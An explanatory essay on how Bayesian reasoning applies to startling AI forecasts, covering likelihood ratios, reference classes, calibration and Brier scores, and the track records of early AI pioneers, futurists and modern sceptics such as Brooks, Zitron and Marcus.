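# How to judge whether an absurd-sounding AI forecast should change one's estimates

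## What it means for a forecast to change an estimate

In 2022 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on short-range world events) gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

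Company leaders, academics, experienced forecasters and essayists all make predictions about AI. A fair number sound absurd at first, and many of those do not come true, but some do. Anyone who hears such a prediction already gives it some probability, if only a vague one, and has to decide how far to move that probability. Statisticians and philosophers usually treat this as a problem in Bayesian probability, where a probability is a degree of belief. The *prior* is the probability a person gives the claim before hearing the new evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how the evidence should change it.

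The 2.3% estimate may have been reasonable despite the Olympiad result, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. It is harder to say how someone who held that estimate in 2022 should have responded to a person who confidently predicted gold by 2025.

That prediction was evidence, and its weight depended on how likely the person was to make it if it were false. Somebody who has predicted human-level AI within five years every year since 1990 would have done so again whatever the facts, so their latest prediction carries almost no weight. A bold prediction carries more weight when it comes from somebody who has passed up a dozen chances to make one. The *likelihood ratio* measures this weight as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

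Forecasts differ from ordinary testimony in that the forecaster has not seen the event. A forecaster can track the truth only through things that already exist, such as test results, trends, unpublished work or a good argument. This limits how high any forecast's likelihood ratio can be.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, or 20%. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, states it as a multiplication:

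prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

In a medical example from *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, one patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a ratio of 3. A positive result therefore changes the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or 43%. The introduction also explains that a test that came back positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would be equally strong evidence, because the strength depends only on the ratio.

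Now take a person who gives 2% to some startling claim about AI, which is odds of 1 to 49. A forecaster predicts it, and the listener judges that this forecaster was five times as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 5 to 49, and 5 out of 54 is about 9%. The listener should still bet against the claim, but it is now more than four times as probable as before. With a ratio of 1 the odds stay at 1 to 49 and nothing changes. With a ratio of 50 they become 50 to 49, a shade better than even. The same three ratios do different things to other priors:

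| Prior | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.3% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 55.6% | 92.6% |

How much a forecast should change an estimate depends mostly on how likely the forecaster would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a forecaster would make a prediction half the time if it were true. If they would also make it half the time if it were false, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the estimate should not change. If they would make a false prediction only one time in ten, the ratio is 5, and at one time in a hundred it is 50. It is therefore most useful to ask how the forecaster could have come to make the prediction without it being true. How the prediction reached the listener also matters. If newspapers report whichever prediction is most startling that week, the listener would have heard a startling one anyway.

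Likelihood ratios from several forecasters multiply if the forecasters reached their views separately. Two independent predictions with a ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 25, which raises an estimate of 2% to 34%. If the second forecaster got the view from reading the first, the combined ratio is little more than 5.

Likelihood ratios far above 50 are common in daily life. Xu's *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of a stranger telling someone his name. The prior odds that a stranger is named Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million, yet most people who heard him give that name would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that it is on his driving licence. That implies a ratio of about 20 million. The reply *Weak Evidence is Common* accepts this for questions that nearly everybody answers honestly, but adds cases where testimony barely changes the odds. If only 12% of people are free of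 overconfidence, it takes evidence of about 8 to 1 to conclude that a given person is one of them, and the person's own word is weaker evidence than that.

The argument over improbable reports is much older than AI. David Hume held that the more unusual an event is, the more that counts against testimony for it. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) recounts how Richard Price, who had brought Thomas Bayes's work to the Royal Society, published a probabilistic challenge to Hume's essay on miracles in 1767. Hume was right that a low prior weighs against a report, but Reppert shows that Hume's rule fails if taken literally. A reader would have to disbelieve a newspaper that named Reppert as a lottery winner, because the chance of winning is smaller than the newspaper's error rate.

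How far a report should change an estimate depends on how much more likely that report is if it is true than if it is false, not on the source's overall error rate. If a newspaper prints the wrong winner of a million-entrant lottery once in a hundred draws, it would wrongly print any particular name only about once in a hundred million draws. Its report is therefore strong enough to outweigh the million-to-one odds against that person winning. A startling AI forecast is weaker evidence, because mistaken forecasts about AI cluster on a few exciting themes. This makes a forecast on one of those themes more likely to appear even if it is false.

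Forecasters often give a probability instead of a flat prediction. A forecaster's "30%" is a conclusion, not a likelihood ratio, so it would be a mistake to multiply one's prior odds by it. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) describes two ways to use it. One can treat the forecaster as a guru and believe what one expects she would believe if she also had one's own extra evidence, or treat her as a peer and give her conclusions the same weight as one's own. Either way, one still has to judge how accurate the forecaster's opinions tend to be.

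### What "it sounds absurd" can mean

A very low prior often begins as a reaction to a claim that is unfamiliar, conflicts with a well-tested model, or belongs to a class of claims that usually fails. The last two are evidence against the claim, but unfamiliarity is almost worthless as evidence in a field that changes fast.

Nobody in 2022 had seen a machine perform at gold level in the Olympiad, so a prediction that one would do so within three years sounded odd. But in a fast-changing field, true predictions sound odd as well as false ones, so the likelihood ratio of oddness is near 1. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives a clear example of someone mistakenly dismissing a claim because it sounds odd. A man hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, and decides that he need not think about it any further. Oddness is stronger evidence against a prediction where little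 changes from year to year. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post on the absurdity heuristic (the habit of judging claims by their surface plausibility) thought the heuristic must count for something even in long-range forecasting.

By contrast, conflict with a well-tested model is strong evidence against a claim, as strong as the model's record in the range where people have tested it. That post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, observes that none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already had in 1850. (One commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, from before physicists counted mass as energy.) Such conflicts are rarer than the word "absurd" suggests. The Olympiad prediction broke no law and at most clashed with a hunch about how quickly software improves. For AI, the serious conflicts are more likely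 to involve quantities, for instance when a forecast needs more chips or electricity by a given date than factories and power stations could deliver.

Some claims are of a kind that usually fails, such as breakthroughs that a company promises for next year while it is raising money. The share of similar claims that have turned out true is the *base rate*, and it should count once, in the prior. A listener who starts at 2% because only 2% of such claims come true would be counting the base rate twice if they lowered the figure again because this claim sounds like the others. It can be hard to decide which claims are similar. Olympiad gold by 2025 was both a confident, dated prediction about AI and a prediction that scores on a hard test would keep rising, and there is no reason to expect those two kinds of prediction to have the same record.

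### Expecting to be persuaded later

If hearing a forecast would raise someone's estimate, not hearing it should lower that estimate. In the earlier example, the listener gives the event a 2% chance, and the forecaster would predict it half the time if it were going to happen and one time in ten if it were not. The listener should therefore expect the prediction with a probability of 10.8%. The estimate rises to 9.3% if the forecaster makes the prediction and falls to 1.1% otherwise. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these two figures average 2%, the listener's original estimate.

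The same balance holds for any evidence. Yudkowsky named it in a 2007 post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and the reference page LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives its standard names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. For a claim H and a possible piece of evidence E:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that the courts took an evil life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof too, since witches pretend to be good. Someone would make the same mistake today by taking a missed AI deadline as proof that the forecasters are fantasists and a met one as proof that the test was too easy.

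In a 2023 essay on worry about AI catastrophe, Joe Carlsmith argued that people who expect to be persuaded later should account for that in their estimates now. He had watched people grow more worried each time a better model came out, including people who had fully expected better models. In his example, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model, and at 10% otherwise. To be consistent, today's estimate has to be 42%, even if the danger feels remote. Carlsmith had made the mistake of not doing this himself. He had published a 5% estimate for catastrophe by 2070 alongside a 65% estimate that the relevant systems would exist by then. Together, these implied that if he saw those systems, he would be about 92% sure that they would not cause a catastrophe. He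 did not expect to feel that confident, and decided that 5% was too low.

The chance that someone's estimate will ever grow x-fold can be at most 1 in x, because a higher chance would by itself raise the average of their possible future estimates above their current one. Someone at 2% can think it at most 50% likely that they will ever reach 4%, and at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 20%. Someone at 0.1% who would move to 5% if most experts came to accept the forecast, and who thinks there is a one in five chance of that happening, should already be at 1% or more.

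All this assumes that evidence would cause the later change of mind. Carlsmith gives the exception of a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once the plane takes off. The flyer is right to ignore that when estimating the risk beforehand.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) responds to Yudkowsky's complaint about people who update slowly in directions that others could foresee. Lewis points out that only the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, has to equal the current estimate. A person who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election in 2022 could expect most news to favour him and raise the estimate to perhaps 63%, while less frequent bad news would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%. Similarly,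 when estimating whether an event will happen before a deadline, each day without the event lowers the estimate slightly, and the small chance of a sudden large rise offsets these likely declines.

A better sign of error is an estimate that moves a lot without becoming much more certain. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) showed that when someone updates correctly, the movement in their beliefs equals the reduction in their uncertainty on average, if both are suitably measured. A reader who jumps to 40% at every impressive model release, falls back to 5% at every dull one, and does this for years without becoming any surer is probably overreacting to both kinds of release.

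### Scoring forecasters and reading their dates

How much a forecast should change someone's estimate depends partly on the forecaster's track record. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Measuring it takes many questions, so one Olympiad is little evidence of how well calibrated the superforecasters are. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

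The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures both calibration and the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones. In its usual modern form, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the specialists' 8.6% scores 0.84. If AI had fallen short, both would have scored under 0.01. Forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe.

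Bold forecasters can look prescient even when they are less accurate than the crowd. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one forecaster says 99%. Nine of the ten events happen. The forecaster was closer than the crowd on those nine, but has the worse Brier score because the extra penalty for the one miss outweighs the nine small gains.

Many AI forecasts are given as a single date, which leaves out the probabilities the forecaster assigns to other dates. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 20% from 2030 to 2035, and 20% later or never. The *modal forecast*, the most likely year, is 2027. The *median forecast*, the date the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late, falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The last 20% lies in the *tail*, the unlikely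 outcomes at either end of the distribution. A journalist could accurately report that the forecaster's most likely year is 2027, and most readers would miss that the forecaster also sees a 75% chance of the milestone not arriving that year. Such gaps between mode and median are normal for dates, because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but may arrive very late.

### Four views

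People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about which numbers to put into it. Some would discount startling forecasts heavily, because most such forecasts have failed and people keep making them whether or not they are true. Others would take them seriously, because people's sense of absurdity has misled them about technology so often that the low prior is itself suspect. More cautious people would defer to panels, in which forecasters or experts answer the same questions and an organiser combines their answers. Still others would judge the reasoning rather than the date or the forecaster, so the same prediction could justify a large change in the estimate or none, depending on the argument behind it.

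## The case for discounting startling forecasts

Since the 1950s, people have been announcing that human-level AI is a decade or two away, including some of the best researchers in the field. Sceptics conclude that a new announcement is probably wrong too, even if nobody can find the flaw in it, because informed listeners often couldn't find the flaw in the old ones either. In Bayesian terms, they think the base rate of success is low and the likelihood ratio is close to 1, since enthusiasts, journalists and companies seeking money would make such forecasts whether or not they were true.

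### Forecasts from the 1950s to the 1980s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". In the same talk, which he and Allen Newell published in 1958, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. The chess forecast took forty years to come true, when the computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 (McCreary, *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*).

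Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion in science. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many of these forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether to correct today's forecasts for past over-optimism. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate the best-known examples. In his most famous line, from 1960 though often dated 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people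 to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. The forecast was still bold, but it's not clear that he meant a machine with general human intelligence.

The most startling quotation is probably unusable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could travel about the moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not trace Minsky's endorsement of that range to before 1981, so it is hard to know what Minsky expected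 in 1970.

Some of the early confidence came from several researchers' belief that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding human thought. Most also expected to learn within a few years how the mind works. Neither belief came from measuring how fast programs were improving. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963, he aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which seemed plausible at the time.

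The boom of the early 1980s was different because it concerned expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The boom ended later in the decade. Sceptics often count it as a second failure like the first, but Muehlhauser disagrees because the excitement was about useful commercial software. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier forecasts.

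Even at the height of the optimism, the famous forecasters were not typical. In the earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. Most of them therefore avoided the excessive optimism their field became known for.

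A reader's comment on *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* suggests that the public record looks worse than the survey because people who think AI will come soon are more likely to think it worth talking about. If so, published forecasts tend to be earlier than the field's typical view, and their failure doesn't show that AI researchers in general were wrong.

### What the reviews counted

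*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. This strengthens the sceptic's case considerably, because if forecasters say "about twenty years" in 1960 and again in 2000, their estimates can't depend much on how close AI actually is.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet. In a post of the same name, Sotala (2016) confirmed that he had coded the data in one way and that a misunderstanding about what they meant had led to a false conclusion in the paper. A sceptic therefore can't cite the study to show that expertise in AI is worthless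 for predicting it. Armstrong, in *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, summarised a later paper in which he, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh still rated expert judgement on AI dates as poor. They thought models did better, and wanted more uncertainty in predictions of every type.

These collections also provide less evidence than one would expect from the number of entries. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close circle tend to rely on the same reasons, so they also tend to make the same mistakes.

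Laplace's rule of succession estimates a rough probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If twenty forecasts have failed and none has succeeded, the rule gives the next forecast a 1 in 22 chance of success, or about 4.5%. If those twenty forecasts fall into three groups, and the forecasts in each group failed because of the same mistake, they count as only three failures, and the chance rises to 1 in 5, or 20%.

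The programmer Dan Luu tested a wider group of forecasters in 2022. He collected predictions old enough to check from the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored them. All of the futurists did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Ray Kurzweil got 7% on the same list of predictions for which his admirers credit him with 86%. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

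For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as good predictors, which he admits could bias the comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge was right half the time. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of bad bets. Caplan's perfect score shows a limit of hit rates, since anyone can raise theirs by making safer predictions.

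Luu's account of how the futurists reasoned may be more useful than the percentages. The poor predictors applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew little about each subject, and seldom examined their own misses. They also overstated evidence. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human lifespans every year, and predicted that within a decade it would add more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual annual gain at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The better predictors knew their fields well and tended to learn from their mistakes.

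Such forecasts have continued to fail. The usual example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to 100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have artificial general intelligence, which he defined as a program that proved theorems in a proof assistant as well as he did. The company did not achieve this. Company leaders also promised that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would transform work that year. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport found that this had not happened outside programming, and described an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

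### Which class does a new forecast belong to?

Suppose somebody in 2026 predicts that within a year AI will do something that most people find absurd. A sceptic might compare the prediction with the guesses of the 1960s or with futurists' predictions about technology in general, while a more sympathetic listener might compare it with other one-year forecasts about AI. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

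The last column below shows the estimate after further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, such as the forecaster's unusually good record.

| Reference class | Starting estimate | After evidence with a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty failed guesses, each counted separately | 4.5% | 19% |
| The same guesses, counted as three groups | 20% | 56% |
| Kurzweil's predictions, as Luu scored them | 7% | 27% |
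| One-year forecasts in the State of AI Report | 48% | 82% |

Two people who disagree only about the reference class can therefore start with estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten, before looking at the forecast itself. Someone who can't decide between classes can average their success rates. A listener who thinks the forecast is equally likely to resemble Kurzweil's and the State of AI Report's should start at about 27%. The State of AI Report's rate is probably too high for a startling forecast, though, because many of its predictions were not meant to be startling.

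These starting estimates are shares of *published* predictions that came true, so they already allow for the fact that somebody made the prediction. A listener who starts at 7% should not raise the figure again just because a futurist made the forecast. Only something that sets this forecast apart from others in its class, and is more common among the true ones, justifies moving to the last column.

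For the same reason, a poor hit rate does not prove that forecasts are uninformative. Suppose that random claims as bold as Kurzweil's would come true 2% of the time. A 7% record would then mean that the odds of a claim coming true rise from 2:98 to 7:93 once we learn that Kurzweil made it, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. If random claims of that boldness also came true 7% of the time, the ratio would be 1. We can't tell from Luu's scores which case applies, because he had no random claims to compare. The sceptic is right in both cases to bet against the prediction, but the hit rate doesn't establish whether the listener should also ignore it.

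The failures of the 1960s may justify expecting AI forecasts to come true late, but they don't support the conclusion that the predicted events will never happen. A computer took four times as long as Simon predicted to beat the world chess champion, but it did beat him. A reader who expects every AI forecast to overrun as badly would take "three years" to mean twelve. That is a heavy discount on the date, yet it still puts the event within the working lives of most people who hear the forecast.

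The strongest objection to grouping a 2026 forecast with the guesses of the 1960s is that some recent forecasts extend a measured trend. Simon had no series of test scores to extend, but forecasters now do, and the Olympiad prediction was partly of this kind. Such forecasts can also be too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is by a forecaster whose January estimate of that year's *time horizons* already looked too low by March. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

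A forecast based on a trend line can still belong to the class of bad forecasts. Kurzweil drew trend lines, but according to Luu, he looked at the general shape of the curve for computer chips and ignored the mechanism behind it, while engineers at the time widely expected the fastest growth to be temporary. A forecast that AI will soon score full marks on some test may extend a good trend. The further forecast that AI will then be able to do everything else assumes that the test measures general ability, as chess was supposed to.

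### Sceptics' own scores

Dismissing a forecast is also making one, and it should be scored the same way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best early critic of AI. *AI prediction case study 2*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, classes his critique as non-expert judgement, based on philosophical argument and comparison with similar cases. Dreyfus was right that the methods of the 1960s would not lead to general intelligence soon. Muehlhauser guesses that he himself would have found the critique persuasive at the time, though he can't be confident. Dreyfus did much worse on chess. He was scathing about chess programs in 1965 and lost to one in 1967. He thought that no amount of counting through alternatives could replace the way good players "zero in" on promising moves, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by counting through alternatives.

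On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". For instance, he had hoped that by then a laboratory would have shown a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, but none had.

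Brooks did not foresee large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of research already published, but he says he had no idea what it would be. He was also too quick to dismiss some results. When a reader asked about a program that had beaten a professional at the video game StarCraft, Brooks (2019) replied that the hype over game playing meant "diddly-squat for the advancement of AI".

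In the summer of 2026, Brooks retired his long tables of predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) scored seven more predictions before their dates had come, which left 19 open. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He now counts cars that remote staff can assist, which makes the prediction easier to prove wrong, but he still expects it to hold.

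Brooks grades some of his other forecasts more leniently. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" when something seems to have arrived sooner than he predicted, but in a form he considers short of the original promise. He had predicted that driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo appears to run such a service, but Brooks argues that it doesn't really count because people intervene remotely and gig workers come out to shut car doors. Many passengers would still say his forecast was wrong.

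The wording of Brooks's predictions also helps his record. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2032 is correct if it happens in 2033, in 2090 or never. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong". Someone who says "not this year" every year about an event that happens in the tenth year will be right nine times out of ten without having warned anyone about it.

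Other sceptics have made riskier claims and done worse. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu reviewed the predictions of the writer Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions that didn't favour right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the posts, and removed the untestable ones. He found that Zitron was wrong on nearly everything. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Zitron also said that Google should fire somebody for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of the year, and Gemini reached 750 million.

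Luu's sample is not random and he scored it alone, but the misses he lists are large. Luu also objects that Zitron is routinely wrong about things he presents as certain. He considers Zitron's reasoning a bigger problem and compares it to Kurzweil's. Both men keep making the same prediction and move the date when it fails, though Kurzweil predicts limitless progress and Zitron predicts that progress will stop.

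In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. They included predictions that there would be no artificial general intelligence, that language models would keep making factual errors, and that few AI companies would make a profit. His record is harder to judge because many of the predictions were that an existing problem would last another year, which is usually safe to predict.

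Marcus had claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were right, but a critic whom he asked to check the list gave him 3.25 out of seven. They disagreed most over his prediction that there would be no massive advance, which he had tied to the absence of a good GPT-5. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 that year, but it did introduce models that reason at length before they answer, which the critic thought was a bigger advance than GPT-5 would have been. Marcus replied that he deserved credit for naming an explicit yardstick when nearly everyone else thought GPT-5 was imminent.

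In the largest count, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the pseudonymous programmer davegoldblatt (2026) extracted 2,218 claims from Marcus's posts and had two AI models score them as of March 2026. Marcus did best on specific technical faults. In a discussion on the site frontpage, readers objected that no person had checked the scores. One also thought Marcus joined safe claims, such as that language models make mistakes, to grand ones that nobody can test. Another proposed giving less credit to a true claim when its author uses it to support a false one. That seems fair, because scoring each claim separately can make a forecaster look good even when the conclusion he draws from them is wrong.

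Marcus has also been wrong about how fast things would change. In a passage he wrote in the summer of 2025 and later published in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he listed a dozen weaknesses of language models and said he saw them competing with human scientists and engineers only in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". About a year later, Luu reported that he had AI build a new text-search engine with its own compiler, using only a few minutes of his own time. He thought the job would once have cost over a million dollars.

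Marcus's biggest claim is that the AI boom is a bubble. In March 2026 one reader of the dataset called this his main error. On 5 November, as AI shares fell sharply, Marcus wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". If it has, he will deserve some credit, reduced by however much his earlier warnings count against him. But his claim is about money, and Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, the models they have already built would keep changing things, and other people would profit from them.

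## The case for taking startling forecasts seriously

Some sceptics have since written about why they were wrong. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to find the most useful ways of doing good. He thought of them as people who paid for mosquito nets and got hens out of cages, and was surprised that most of them wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. He worried in a Vox article that the movement was losing its way over a technology that didn't exist. Matthews now writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

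People who take startling forecasts seriously make two arguments. The first is that listeners start with too low a prior because a forecast feels absurd. The second is that certain people who sounded absurd have been right so often that their next forecast is strong evidence, with a high likelihood ratio. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

### How far to trust a feeling of absurdity

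In his 2007 post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky grants that judging claims by their surface plausibility usually works. It fails for a helium balloon, which rises even though most objects fall. Anyone who knows why things fall can calculate how fast the balloon will rise, and that calculation should override the impression of absurdity. People also go wrong when they reject good abstract evidence because the result looks silly. The failure that matters most for AI occurs when the surface features of a process change too fast for anyone to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky thinks this is usually true of the future over fifty years. In AI, it can be true over a single year. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 2% to about 41% between late 2024 and the end of 2025.

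His example of the harm is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares in a radio-telephone company. De Forest had said it would be possible to send a human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", and his accusers called this absurd and deliberately misleading. Engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

Yudkowsky goes further and claims that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to rule things out as absurd. His evidence is thin. One commenter objected that the absurd-sounding things that later happened are a highly self-selected sample, since nobody remembers most of those that didn't. Another quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers but also laughed at Bozo the Clown.

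A more modest argument in the same comments holds up better. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance to each of ten absurd-sounding claims, another gives each claim 10%, and one of the claims comes true. The second person gave that claim ten times as much probability. The first person did better on each of the nine that failed by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and those nine gains multiply to about 2.4. That is too little to offset the tenfold difference, so overall the second person gave about four times as much probability to what actually happened.

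Whether 1% is too low depends on the base rate, meaning how often claims of that kind come true. Even 0.1% would be generous for a perpetual-motion machine, but it is hard to defend for a claim about AI that breaks no known physical law, since 7% of Kurzweil's predictions came true under Luu's harsh scoring. This argument can raise a prior from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, but making a startling forecast probable takes evidence about the forecast or the forecaster.

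### What Matthews and Aaronson got wrong

Matthews has tried to identify the rules of thumb that misled him. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream institutions would be responding. Computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions are worse at predicting than he had thought, or have less reason to try.

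Insurers' silence counts against a forecast only to the extent that they would have spoken up if it were true. Suppose they would stay silent 90% of the time if a huge change were coming, and 99% of the time if it were not. Their silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.91, which lowers an estimate of 2% to about 1.8%, though Matthews had treated it as close to decisive.

Matthews also had a bias against anything that sounded futuristic. He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but the argument for AI that could outsmart people took too many imaginative leaps for him. In 2015 nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case did rest on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. He still thinks that kind of speculation often goes badly wrong, but he believes he was mistaken to give it no weight at all.

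The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a subtler error. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. His "uncertainty was in the exponent", as he put it. In *On being wrong about AI*, from late 2023, he wrote that he had thought he was being radically uncertain, but had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change, not on those who expected the world to stay much the same.

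Taken literally, uncertainty in the exponent implies a substantial chance that superhuman AI will arrive soon. A person with no idea whether the wait will be closer to one year or to 10,000 might give equal probability to each factor of ten: 25% to 1–10 years, 25% to 10–100, and so on. This gives a 25% chance of superhuman AI within a decade and a 50% chance within a century. It would be reasonable to reject this spread, but doing so requires a better argument than "nobody knows".

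Aaronson trusted the inaction of experts, much as Matthews did. In 2014 it struck him that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about.

Aaronson's account also limits the credit his opponents deserve. He says Yudkowsky expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI and did not foresee that making neural networks bigger would be enough. One reader told Aaronson that he had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. If so, Yudkowsky's success is weaker evidence that his next forecast will be right, because his reasoning for the earlier one was partly mistaken.

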